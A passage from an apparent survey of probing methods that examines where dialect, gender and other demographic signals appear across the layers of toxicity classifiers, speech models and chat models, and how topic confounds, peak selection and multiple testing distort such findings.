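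3. Layer 3 fills in the agreement number for the remaining texts, such as "the kids next door walks".
4. Layer 4 holds only a toxicity score, which is 1 for an insult plus 1 for the dialect's pattern. It works out the pattern afresh from the *-s* and plural numbers and ignores the agreement number.

The classifier flags every text that scores 1 or more, which includes every harmless text in the dialect. An auditor trains a logistic regression probe on each layer, reverses any dialect information the probe detects there, and checks whether the classifier's decisions change.

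| Layer | Probe accuracy | Do verdicts change when the auditor reverses what the probe reads? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | The probe reads nothing |
| 2 | 80% | No |
| 3 | 100% | No |
| 4 | 75% | Yes |

In layer 1 the probe fails because neither number alone distinguishes the dialects. Verbs end in *-s* equally often in both, and subjects are plural equally often. In layer 2 the probe correctly identifies the dialect of the 60% of texts with an agreement number and guesses for the rest. In layer 4 a score of 1 could mean either an insult in standard English or a harmless text in the dialect, so the probe guesses for half of the texts.

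The onset is therefore layer 2, the peak is layer 3, and the effect appears in layer 4. If the auditor erased the agreement number at the peak, the classifier would keep flagging every harmless text in the dialect.

The answers also depend on the auditor's tools. An MLP probe could combine the *-s* and plural numbers and score 100% from layer 1, which would move the onset to that layer. Changing the *-s* number in any of the first three layers alters verdicts, although a linear probe learns nothing from that number. A finding of no effect applies only to the numbers the auditor edited.

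Trained networks show similar mismatches. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how the 80-layer chat model Llama-3.3-70B represents a conversation partner's unstated expertise. Probes identified the correct one of four expertise levels 79% of the time at layer 8, but did little better than chance by layer 40. The researchers then added the difference between the model's activations for two expertise levels to one layer at a time. Adding it at layer 8 produced 1% of the full change in a measure taken at the last layer, while adding it at layer 36 produced 86%. They tested one model on 28 synthetic dialogues, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. Some final-layer vectors predicted the count well but had no effect on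 the answer, while some middle-layer vectors changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them.

### Why a later layer cannot add information

The toy probe's accuracy rises from 50% at layer 1 to 100% at layer 3, but layer 3 contains no information about the dialect that layer 1 lacks. The network computes layer 2 from layer 1 and layer 3 from layer 2, so a more complex probe could get the same results from layer 1 by first repeating those calculations.

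Information theory states this as the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, apply to neural networks. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Here X is the dialect of a text, Y its representation in an earlier layer and Z its representation in a later one. In the toy network, layers 1 to 3 each hold one full bit about the dialect. Layer 4 holds half a bit, because it settles the question for half of the texts and leaves the other half at even odds.

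Processing can make information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw data. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time to escape the lion. They trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. The probes' error rate fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw image to 31% in the last block of layers.

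*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) redefines information as what an observer can learn from a limited set of examples. Under that definition, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can increase information. Voita and Titov's compression scores depend on how much data a probe needs, so they too can rise from one layer to the next.

When probe accuracy rises with depth, the network has used knowledge of language stored in its weights to rearrange what the text already revealed, adding no new information about the author. The probes on ResNet-50 predicted the categories that the network was trained to output, so training pushed that information towards a form that a linear classifier can read. Training a toxicity classifier creates no such pressure on dialect information unless dialect helps the classifier match the annotators' labels, so probe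 accuracy for dialect may rise, fall or do both with depth.

The inequality applies to complete layers. If an auditor saves the vector of only one word piece per layer, that vector can gain information about dialect from other words in later layers, even though the layer as a whole can't. The inequality also assumes that nothing bypasses the earlier layer. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half and passed the image directly to later layers. Their probes showed that the skipped half carried no useful signal.

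### Peaks and plateaus

Naming a single peak layer can make a signal's location seem more precise than it is. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) show this with Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that processes speech without a separate audio encoder. They trained linear probes on all 48 layers and on the input to the first, using recordings of Americans reading sentences aloud. For each property, they report the peak layer, the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak, and the unbroken range of layers that score at least 95% of the peak score.

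| Property | Peak layer | Score at peak | Earliest layer within one standard error | Range within 95% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect region (eight US regions) | 10 | F1 0.25 | 9 | 8–10 |
| Recorded sex of speaker | 8 | F1 0.998 | 8 | 1–33 |
| Identity of speaker | 6 | 99.7% accuracy | 6 | 3–8 |

Saying that the model encodes sex "in layer 8" would be misleading, because 33 consecutive layers do almost equally well. The signal for dialect region has a narrower range but is weak, though well above the majority baseline of 0.035. The labels cover regional accents and have no category for AAE. Rahul and colleagues also warn that they picked each peak from 49 candidates, so small fluctuations in the scores could change which candidate scores highest.

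Researchers can also estimate the onset directly. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) trained each probe on a layer together with all the layers below it. If a probe first gets an example right when layer 5 is added, that example counts as resolved at layer 5. The average of these layers over all examples estimates where the network computes the property. Because each probe still has access to the earlier layers, scores shouldn't fall when a later layer discards information, although the extra inputs can cause overfitting.

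### Gender and age in language models

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad search for authors' attributes across the layers of language models. The researchers probed two models in the BERT family, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in eight versions of different sizes. The texts were Trustpilot product reviews whose authors had stated their age and gender, and posts by men and women from Reddit, the fitness site Fitocracy and the Facebook pages of politicians and other public figures. The age task was to separate reviewers under 35 from those over 45. The probe was an MLP trained on the average of a layer's word-piece vectors.

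Gender probes on the last layer of the larger RoBERTa had F1 scores that ranged from 57.3 on posts by members of Congress to 80.7 on posts by other public figures. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that gender shows less in formal writing. The comparison is rough because men wrote 75% of the Congress posts in the source data, while women wrote 67% of the others, and F1 is sensitive to these proportions.

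Scores tended to be higher in later layers, but the differences between layers were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. For one version of DeBERTa, lower layers often did better. For comparison, the team trained probes to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and their accuracy rose much more clearly with depth. They conclude that information about authors is much more diffuse than information about grammar. They confirmed the general pattern using description length, but chose the layer mainly by F1.

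The team also probed versions of the larger RoBERTa that others had trained further on tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. This training either left the information about authors unchanged or reduced it, mostly in the last five to ten of the model's 24 layers. But Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that training BERT on sentiment made race easier to predict. The results may differ because they trained and probed BERT on tweets from the same collection, whereas SocioProbe's sentiment model was trained on film reviews and probed on other kinds of text. Differences between the attributes may also matter. A layer-by-layer map of a general language model may therefore not hold for a toxicity classifier built from it, particularly in the top layers, so an auditor has to probe the finished classifier.

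Later work on chat models also finds user attributes in higher layers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of Gemma and Llama models and beat the baselines in some later layers for nearly every attribute and dataset. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) found that probes on LLaMa2Chat generally became more accurate with depth. However, this second study added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and probed the last word. That wording prompts the model to work out the attribute. A moderation system receives no such prompt, so probe accuracy could change differently with depth.

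### Swapping parts of a classifier

An alternative to comparing layers is to exchange parts between two networks and measure how much the leakage changes. Elazar and Goldberg exchanged the LSTM and the embedding table, which supplies a vector for each word, between two versions of their tweet sentiment classifier. One version was the ordinary, leaky classifier. While the other, "guarded" version was being trained, five additional networks tried to predict race from its representations, and the classifier was rewarded when they failed. The exchange produced two hybrids, and a new probe then tried to predict race from each of the four classifiers.

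| | Leaky embeddings | Guarded embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky LSTM | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Guarded LSTM | 59.3% | 54.8% |

The probe would be 50% accurate by chance. Replacing the leaky LSTM with the guarded one lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points with leaky embeddings and by 13 points with guarded ones. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the LSTM causes most of the leakage. Replacing the leaky embeddings with guarded ones had a smaller and less consistent effect, lowering accuracy by 4.5 points with the guarded LSTM but raising it by 3.3 points with the leaky one. Because the effect of replacing one part depends on the other, neither accounts for a fixed share of the leakage.

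Combining parts from separately trained networks could have broken the classifier, so Elazar and Goldberg trained new sentiment classifiers on the hybrids' representations. The hybrids still worked reasonably well. The new classifiers labeled 65.4% and 60.9% of tweets correctly, compared with 67.5% and 63.8% for the original pair.

The LSTM cannot have created the dialect information, by the data processing inequality. The information came from the words, and the LSTM determined how much of it a probe could recover from the final vector. The embeddings still mattered for some words. Tweets whose dialect the probes consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed, and Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words appeared too infrequently in training for the guarded version to neutralise them. The experiment identifies the part that controls leakage, but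 it doesn't measure the effect of dialect on the sentiment verdict, because Elazar and Goldberg scored only the probe after each swap and not how differently the classifier treated the two dialects.

### A feature of AAE in speech models

Most layer-by-layer work on dialect in text uses labels that come partly from the words themselves. With speech, a researcher can avoid this by labeling a single pronunciation. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) studies a common feature of AAE in which speakers drop a consonant from a group at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". Speakers of other varieties of English do this too, under somewhat different conditions.

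Mojarad and Tang took their recordings from sections of the Corpus of Regional African American Language with 156 speakers from Washington, DC and Detroit. They used software that aligns speech with text to classify each pronunciation as full or reduced. The final set had 3,409 full and 3,351 reduced examples of seven consonant groups. They limited each word to 400 examples so that a common word like "just" couldn't dominate the set, and never tested a probe on a speaker from its training data.

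The study probed two frozen networks with twelve layers each. The first was wav2vec 2.0, trained on 960 hours of untranscribed audio. The second was the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The probes were small MLPs used for two tasks.

The first task was to detect whether the speaker had dropped the final consonant. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 80%. For wav2vec 2.0, it peaked at layer 5, dipped, rose again around layer 9 and fell after layer 10. For Whisper, it rose and then levelled off. When Mojarad and Tang cut the data to 676 examples to make the seven groups equally common, accuracy fell and the curves became unstable. The shape of a layer curve can therefore depend on how much data the probe has.

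The second task was to identify the missing consonant. A speaker who drops the last sound of "want" or "hand" leaves only an *n*. Mojarad and Tang trained probes on the *n* in such reduced words to predict whether the full word ended in *nt* or *nd*, then tested them on full pronunciations. Accuracy peaked near layer 9 in both networks, at 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper. Two variants that also used full pronunciations for training gave similar curves, peaking between 93% and 96%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 46% to 53%.

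In wav2vec 2.0, the same dialect feature peaks at layer 5 when the probe detects whether a consonant is missing, and at layer 9 when it identifies which one. Mojarad and Tang interpret the second result as evidence that the networks represent a reduced word as a variant of its full form. Another explanation is that the networks recognise the word. They processed the whole utterance, and the probe's training and test sets had different speakers but could share words, so a probe could have learned that "want" ends in *nt*. Testing on words absent from the probe's training data would help distinguish these explanations.

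### Choosing among many locations

Searching many layers for the highest score also tends to inflate that score. Suppose all 12 layers of a classifier encode dialect equally well, and a probe's true accuracy on each is 70%. With 500 test tweets, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 73% on average, and the auditor would report a peak that doesn't exist. In practice the inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers are similar and the auditor tests them on the same tweets, so the errors are partly shared. But it grows with the number of places searched. Among 1,000 independent locations with no information about dialect, the best would score about 57%.

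In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) addressed this problem by searching 1,089 locations inside Mistral-7B, a text-generating language model rather than a classifier. Of these, 33 were points in the main sequence of layers, and 32 were the outputs of feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. The other 1,024 were attention heads, small components that pass information between words.

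Robbani's score, called fidelity, measures whether demographic groups whose opinions differ more are also further apart in the model. It does not measure a probe's accuracy. For 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, Robbani calculated how differently each pair had answered American opinion surveys and how far apart the two groups' representations were in the model. Fidelity is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances. A score of 1 means that the pairs fall in the same order in both sets, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Robbani computed fidelity separately for six combinations of attributes, such as age with party.

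To measure what chance alone could produce, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data 2,000 times, scored all 1,024 heads each time and kept only the best score. The 95th percentile of these best scores was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the attributes. The best of 1,024 heads can therefore reach a fidelity of 0.4 by chance, even though that score would look impressive for one head considered alone. With the real labels, the best heads beat the 95th percentile for all six combinations.

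Passing that test shows that some signal exists, but the best head's score is still likely to be too high. Robbani therefore corrected it in two further ways. The first was to choose the best head using three wordings of the prompt and score it on a fourth. The second was to choose it using half of the groups and score it on the other half, and Robbani repeated this 200 times. The table gives the range of the two corrected scores. Its last column shows the result of a separate experiment that replaced the output of all the heads in layer 11 with their output for a different group, to see whether the model's answers moved towards that group's real opinions.

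| Attributes | Fidelity of best head | After correction | p-value for an effect at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.27 |

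The correction matters most for race and religion, where fidelity falls by roughly a third to a half. The location is also uncertain there, since no head ranked first in more than 22 of the 200 splits. For religion and party, one head in layer 11 ranked first in 87.

An auditor of a toxicity classifier could adapt either method. The auditor could choose the layer using text from one set of authors and report the probe's accuracy on text from another set. Or the auditor could shuffle the dialect labels many times, retrain the probes on every layer after each shuffle, and compare the best score from the real labels with the best scores from the shuffled ones.

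The clearest effect in Robbani's experiment was for race and ideology, which had the second-lowest fidelity. No other result survived a correction for the number of tests, including those for the combinations with the highest fidelity, age with party and education with income. Robbani also replaced the output of only the head that had scored well across all six combinations, but this did not move the answers in the right direction in the three combinations tested that way.

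Robbani had chosen layer 11 before testing for effects across the network. A search of all 32 layers, corrected for multiple testing, found no significant effect for any combination (the lowest p-value was 0.066). The experiment had little statistical power, with 12 pairs of groups per combination, and even replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Six combinations are also too few to establish how fidelity and effect are related in general. Robbani edited only one layer at a time, so the model may have relied on copies of the same information in other layers.

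## When a probe reads topic or content instead of the speaker

A probe can beat chance on new texts, even in a fairly chosen layer, without detecting dialect. Training fits the probe to any pattern in the representations that correlates with the labels. If speakers of two dialects tend to write about different topics, the probe can predict the dialect from the topic.

### How confounding works

Topic, like any other property of the texts, confounds a dialect probe only if it is both correlated with dialect in the probe's data and encoded in the representation. If both groups wrote about every topic equally often, even a layer that encoded topic perfectly would not help the probe. In practice, most layers of a text classifier encode something about topic, so the auditor mainly has to worry about the correlation.

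Suppose a collection of 2,000 tweets about the weather looks like this. The numbers are invented.

| Dialect | Tweets about heat | Tweets about snow |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 800 | 200 |
| SAE | 200 | 800 |

A probe that detects only the topic can label every tweet about heat AAE and every tweet about snow SAE, and be right for 1,600 of the 2,000 tweets, or 80%. "It is too hot to sleep" and "There is snow on the porch" contain no grammar specific to either dialect. If the auditor discards tweets until each topic is half AAE and half SAE, the same rule is right 50% of the time.

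More generally, if the groups are the same size, a share a of the AAE texts and a smaller share b of the SAE texts concern the topic, and the layer reveals the topic correctly with probability q, the accuracy of a topic-only probe is

1/2 + (a − b)(2q − 1)/2

With a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and q = 1, this gives 80%. If the layer reveals the topic only 90% of the time, it gives 74%. Small imbalances matter too. Elazar and Goldberg's probe predicted race from a sentiment classifier with 64.5% accuracy, on data they had balanced for sentiment but not for topic. A single well-encoded topic that made up 65% of one group's tweets and 35% of the other's would produce about the same accuracy. We therefore can't rule out topic as the explanation from the score alone, though this isn't evidence that topic explains their result.

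Whether topic counts as a confound also depends on the auditor's claim. It is a confound if the auditor claims that a layer encodes AAE grammar. But if the claim is that a system treats older and younger people differently, the system may do so partly through the topics they choose, using topic as a proxy for age.

### Where confounds come from

Blodgett's dialect labels start from where people live, so any topic tied to a place can correlate with the label. "The MARTA train is late" is about Atlanta, and "The Vashon ferry is late" is about an island near Seattle. The sentences have the same grammar, but a probe could learn to associate the first with AAE and the second with SAE.

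A probe can appear to detect dialect when it is reading the main-task label. If most AAE tweets in a dataset were happy, for example, a probe could guess that "What a great day" was AAE from its sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg prevented this by balancing sentiment and dialect, but balancing is enough only if the classifier makes the same errors in both dialects. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, Sap and colleagues' classifier flagged 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. On equal numbers of each, a probe that detected only these verdicts could guess AAE for every flagged tweet and white-aligned for the rest, and be right 69% of the time. This leakage would result from the unequal flagging, whatever its cause, so it couldn't explain why the classifier flagged more AAE tweets.

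Profanity is harder to classify, because some of it belongs to the dialect. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes an AAE construction in which "ass" adds emphasis. One example tweet mentions a stranger who "knew about her ass", where "her" alone would give the basic meaning. Many Black speakers also use the n-word, a reclaimed slur, in a friendly way. A probe that detects swear words will therefore do well on many AAE tweets, but it will also label "Get off your ass and vote" AAE and miss "He be working out", which has habitual *be* and no swearing.

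Individual authors are a confound when their texts appear in both the training and test data. Suppose one woman in a gender dataset ends most of her tweets with "ok bye now". The probe can learn to associate the phrase with the label "female" and classify her remaining tweets correctly without learning anything about women in general. PAN16 has only 436 authors, so it carries this risk unless the auditor tests the probe on authors outside its training data, as Barrett and colleagues did.

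The last confound comes from Blodgett's labels, which depend partly on the tweets' own words. If the labeling model marks "iont think so" as AAE because of the spelling *iont*, balancing can't help, because the probe can rely on the same word that helped determine the label. Harris and colleagues add that some of the tweets may come from people who aren't Black and who imitate AAE, often incorrectly. A probe that matches the labels on those tweets is detecting vocabulary rather than the speaker's identity.

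### Swearing and grammar in toxicity verdicts

Harris and colleagues tried to find out which parts of AAE lead toxicity classifiers to flag it. They trained one BERT classifier on each of the two collections of labelled tweets that Sap and colleagues had examined, using the 24,783 and 50,487 tweets they could retrieve. They then ran both classifiers on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE.

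To test word choice, they replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word. The table shows the percentage of tweets in each category.

| Tweets | Offensive (smaller set) | Hate (smaller set) | Abusive (larger set) | Hate (larger set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 28.5 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| With swear words | 96.2 | 2.5 | 67.8 | 27.9 |
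| Same tweets, words replaced | 64.1 | 1.9 | 51.0 | 5.5 |

Replacing the words cut the share of tweets flagged in either category by 33 percentage points for the first classifier and 39 for the second. Most of the tweets were still flagged, though some had not really changed. In a check of 50, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. One classifier still labeled "Brittany dry butt" offensive, and the other still labeled it abusive. The second classifier gave 217 tweets a harsher label, changing it from "abusive" to "hate."

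To test whether grammar affected the classifiers' labels, Harris and colleagues made a dictionary of words and phrases in four categories: auxiliary verbs (such as *finna*, "about to"), markers of habitual or long-standing action ("he be", "I been"), words placed before a verb (*ain't*, "they done"), and sentence patterns such as double negatives. They compared the tweets that matched each category with all 50,000 tweets. The first classifier labeled 25.4% to 28.7% of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28.5% of all tweets. The second labeled 20.3% to 21.7% abusive, compared with 19.9% of all tweets. They conclude that these four categories had little effect.

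The evidence about swearing is stronger than the evidence about grammar, because only the swearing test changed the texts. The grammar test compared some AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, and many of the others probably had dialect features missing from the dictionary. The dictionary also includes "wanna" and "gonna", which speakers of most varieties of American English use. Only 138 tweets matched the sentence patterns. Harris and colleagues recommend that future work compare AAE grammar directly with its SAE equivalent. They also didn't run the classifiers on SAE tweets, so their figures don't show how much of the gap between the dialects comes from swearing. Spelling may account for some of it too, since Resende and colleagues saw Detoxify's score jump for "Cant fuhgit you".

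The result gives strong reason to expect that a toxicity classifier encodes profanity. If the AAE tweets in the probe's data contain more profanity than the other tweets, swear words can produce both high flagging rates and high probe accuracy, even if the classifier doesn't represent the dialect itself.

### Why probes use correlated features

A dialect probe can use topic and sentiment even when the layer also contains a dialect signal clear enough on its own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* under three assumptions, the first two of which favour the probe.

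1. The representation divides neatly into numbers that depend on the attribute and numbers that depend on the main task, and the network is frozen.
2. The attribute's own numbers are enough for a linear probe to classify every training text correctly.
3. Consider a probe that uses only the attribute's numbers, and the training texts closest to its decision boundary. For those texts, the main-task numbers also separate the two groups.

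The probe in the proof is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training text. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary under mild conditions if the groups are separable and training continues long enough. Kumar and colleagues show that, under the three assumptions, this probe always gives some weight to the main-task numbers.

In an invented example, each of four tweets has a dialect number and a sentiment number. The dialect number is positive for African American English (AAE) and negative for Standard American English (SAE), and larger values mean more dialect markers. The sentiment number is 1 for a happy tweet and −1 for a sad one. One probe uses only the dialect number, and the other adds the two numbers.

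| Tweet | Dialect number | Sentiment number | Distance from boundary, dialect only | Distance from boundary, both numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, few markers, happy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| AAE, many markers, sad | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| SAE, few markers, sad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| SAE, many markers, happy | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four tweets correctly. The nearest tweet is 1 unit from the first probe's boundary and 1.41 units from the second's, so max-margin training chooses the second. The data as a whole are balanced, with one happy and one sad tweet in each dialect. But sentiment goes with dialect only in the two tweets with few markers, and those two determine the boundary. As a result, the second probe can mislabel new texts. For example, a happy SAE tweet with a dialect number of −0.5 and a sentiment number of 1 has a total of 0.5, so the probe labels it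 AAE.

The general proof starts with the dialect-only probe and rotates its boundary by a small angle θ towards the main-task numbers. The contribution of the attribute's numbers is multiplied by cos θ, a loss of about θ²/2, while the contribution of the main-task numbers grows in proportion to sin θ, which is about θ. At 0.1 radians, or roughly six degrees, the loss is 0.5%, but the weight on the main-task numbers has risen from zero to 10% of the probe's total length. By the third assumption, that weight pushes each of the nearest texts further from the boundary. The other texts start further away, so a small enough rotation doesn't bring any of them too close. Some rotated probe therefore always has a wider margin than the dialect-only probe. If the attribute has only one number of its own, Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse, that the probe uses the main-task numbers only if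 the third assumption holds.

The proof shows that the unwanted weight isn't zero, but not that it is large. Real representations also don't divide as neatly as the proof assumes. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to measure how much the correlation affects a probe's score.

In one experiment, the main task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of a negation word such as "no" or "never". Negation is more common in contradictions. The researchers trained RoBERTa only on examples without negation words, so that it would not learn to use them. They then froze the model and trained probes for negation on several datasets. The datasets differed in κ, the share of examples in which the attribute matched the main-task label.

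When κ was 0.5, neither label gave any information about the other, and the probe was right about half of the time. The probe's accuracy rose with κ, even though the classifier stayed the same. An auditor who saw only the higher scores would have wrongly concluded that the classifier encoded negation. Accuracy also rose with κ in an artificial task where the attribute was sentence length. In another test, where the representation did contain the attribute, the probe was already about 94.5% accurate when κ was 0.5, and the correlation raised its accuracy further.

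Kumar and colleagues measured the probes' reliance on the correlation with a spuriousness score:

|1 − A/A*|

A is the probe's accuracy on the examples that break the correlation. A* is the accuracy, on the same examples, of a comparison probe trained on data in which the main-task label never varies, so there is no correlation to learn. In the weather example, the topic-only probe is wrong about every AAE tweet on snow and every SAE tweet on heat, so A is 0 and the score is 1. A probe that classified those tweets as accurately as the comparison probe would score 0. In all the tests of probe quality, the score rose with κ.

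The pattern also appeared in a sentiment classifier trained only on tweets that Blodgett's method labels SAE. A dialect probe performed at chance when κ was 0.5 and improved as κ rose. Elazar and Goldberg, however, found leakage on balanced tweets. The results may differ because Kumar and colleagues sampled only 10,000 tweets and trained each probe for a single pass through the data, which may have been too little to pick up a weak signal, or because their classifier saw no AAE while learning the task.

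A confounded probe does further damage when researchers use it to erase an attribute. One common method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses from the representation, and repeats. If the probe relies partly on sentiment, the method deletes sentiment too. Kumar and colleagues applied the method to classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute, so it should have changed nothing. For every κ above 0.5, it reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing and left two tweet classifiers with accuracy below 60%. A fall in main-task accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that a classifier had used the attribute. In the artificial task with κ at 0.8, stopping the erasure as soon as accuracy fell left the classifier more sensitive to sentence length than it was originally.

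Adversarial training, the method behind Elazar and Goldberg's "guarded" classifiers, also failed to remove the attribute. It reduced the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation without eliminating it, and brought no significant reduction for the tweet classifiers. The negation probe's accuracy did not fall to 50% but stopped near κ, the accuracy expected if only main-task information is left. A representation that still contained the attribute could also produce that accuracy.

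### High scores on invented conversations

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reported that LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model, has a "user model", an internal representation of the user. Linear probes on its layers identified a user's age group with up to 98% accuracy, gender with 94%, education with 96% and socioeconomic status with 97%.

The researchers couldn't find enough real conversations with demographic labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 of them, playing both the user and the assistant. For gender, the researchers told the models the user's gender and asked for a conversation that reflected it. A language model given this instruction is likely to choose topics and phrases that it associates with men or women, and a probe can easily recover the label from those.

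The researchers used GPT-4 to check the data. It agreed with the assigned age, gender and status in 88% to 95% of conversations, counted between 101 and 171 topics per attribute, and found that at most 1.3% of the imagined users showed some attribute other than the assigned one. These checks don't show that male and female users discussed the same topics equally often. High agreement may even be a warning sign, since it means the attribute was obvious from the text. The probes became more accurate with depth, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't simply picking up the raw text, but topic can also become easier to extract in later layers.

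Adding a probe's direction to ten layers also changed the model's answers to the test questions in the expected way 93% to 100% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. After a shift towards low socioeconomic status, for example, the model answered that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. But a direction learned from stereotyped conversations may represent the stereotyped content rather than the user's group, and adding it would still produce stereotyped answers.

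When 19 real people used the system, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. All 19 had college degrees and 17 were between 18 and 34. Guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time. The participants were too few and too similar for the trial to show that the probes work on real users.

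Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential claims from probing studies, including the claim that language models represent their users' demographics. Compared with what the input text alone predicts, some of the four held up, while the text itself largely explained others. Garg proposes that researchers compare every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from some simple information that the researcher chooses in advance, such as topic. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

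(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If topic alone predicts dialect with 80% accuracy and the full text predicts it with 95%, a probe that scores 83% has recovered a fifth of the 15-point gap, and one that scores 92% has recovered four fifths. An auditor who compared both probes only with the 50% chance level would miss most of this difference, because they score 33 and 42 points above chance.

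The right floor depends on the question. Comparing a probe's score with a topic floor shows whether a layer encodes anything about dialect beyond topic, while a floor based on all the words shows whether it encodes anything beyond vocabulary. The ceiling matters too. In one of Garg's experiments, on a statistical task with exactly known reference points, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information, and the probe recovered about the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling as before.

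### Topic and demographics in real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated the search for user attributes with conversations written by real people, using two datasets in which users reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various chat models. Participants chose their own topics, although for most conversations they were instructed to pick something controversial or related to their values. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States, and about three quarters of these conversations started from one of 560 prepared prompts.

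The linear probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, used the vector for the last token of each conversation. The best F1 scores, averaged over groups, were around 40 out of 100 with all the groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50. The two-group tests used easy contrasts, such as people aged 18 to 24 against those over 55 in PRISM. Even the later layers that beat the baselines scored far below those in the dashboard study. The comparison isn't exact, because the models, the scoring and the probe's position in the text also differ. Still, prompting a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the attributes of PRISM users worked little better. It beat always naming the largest group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

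The study didn't balance topics when training its probes, so we can't tell how much of the score of 70 comes from topic. In PRISM, topic could have helped the probes, because younger, unmarried and non-white users discussed job searches more often, and women discussed travel and managing relationships more often. The opening topic is a less likely explanation in the Community Alignment Dataset, where the researchers describe the prepared openings as randomly assigned, but users still steered the rest of the conversation.

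Most of the study examines how the models answer questions after a conversation. The researchers appended questions about benefits, medical care, law, politics and salaries to each conversation, 50 per subject, and recorded the answers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.6 27B. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and was at most $883. Recommendations for individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

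They then compared pairs of PRISM users, grouping the pairs by whether the two users had the same topic and whether they belonged to the same demographic group. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users, with all demographic attributes combined.

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

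Two users with the same topic and group differ by $1,483. A change of topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, and a change of group adds $4 to $25. Topic had the larger effect for all three models and all five subjects, but most of the variation comes from something other than topic or group. PRISM's 22 topic clusters are broad and may hide much of what the users discussed.

Regression models gave a similar ranking, with topic features generally the most important. The researchers predicted each conversation's average answer from its topic, the user's demographics and many features of the language, such as emotion, politeness and readability. They used ElasticNet, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors. For Llama's salary advice on the Community Alignment Dataset, the regression explained 78% of the variation. Its largest topic coefficient was 4,218, compared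 with 84 for its largest demographic one. Llama tended to suggest higher salaries in conversations that mentioned luxury travel and lower ones in those that mentioned budgets or job searches.

Topic can act as a proxy for a user's demographics. Younger users talk about job searches more often, and the models recommend lower salaries after such conversations, so younger users get slightly lower recommendations on average. This can happen without the models inferring anyone's age. Likewise, users in Europe and the Americas talk more about pets, and the models more often advise people who have talked about pets to see a doctor.

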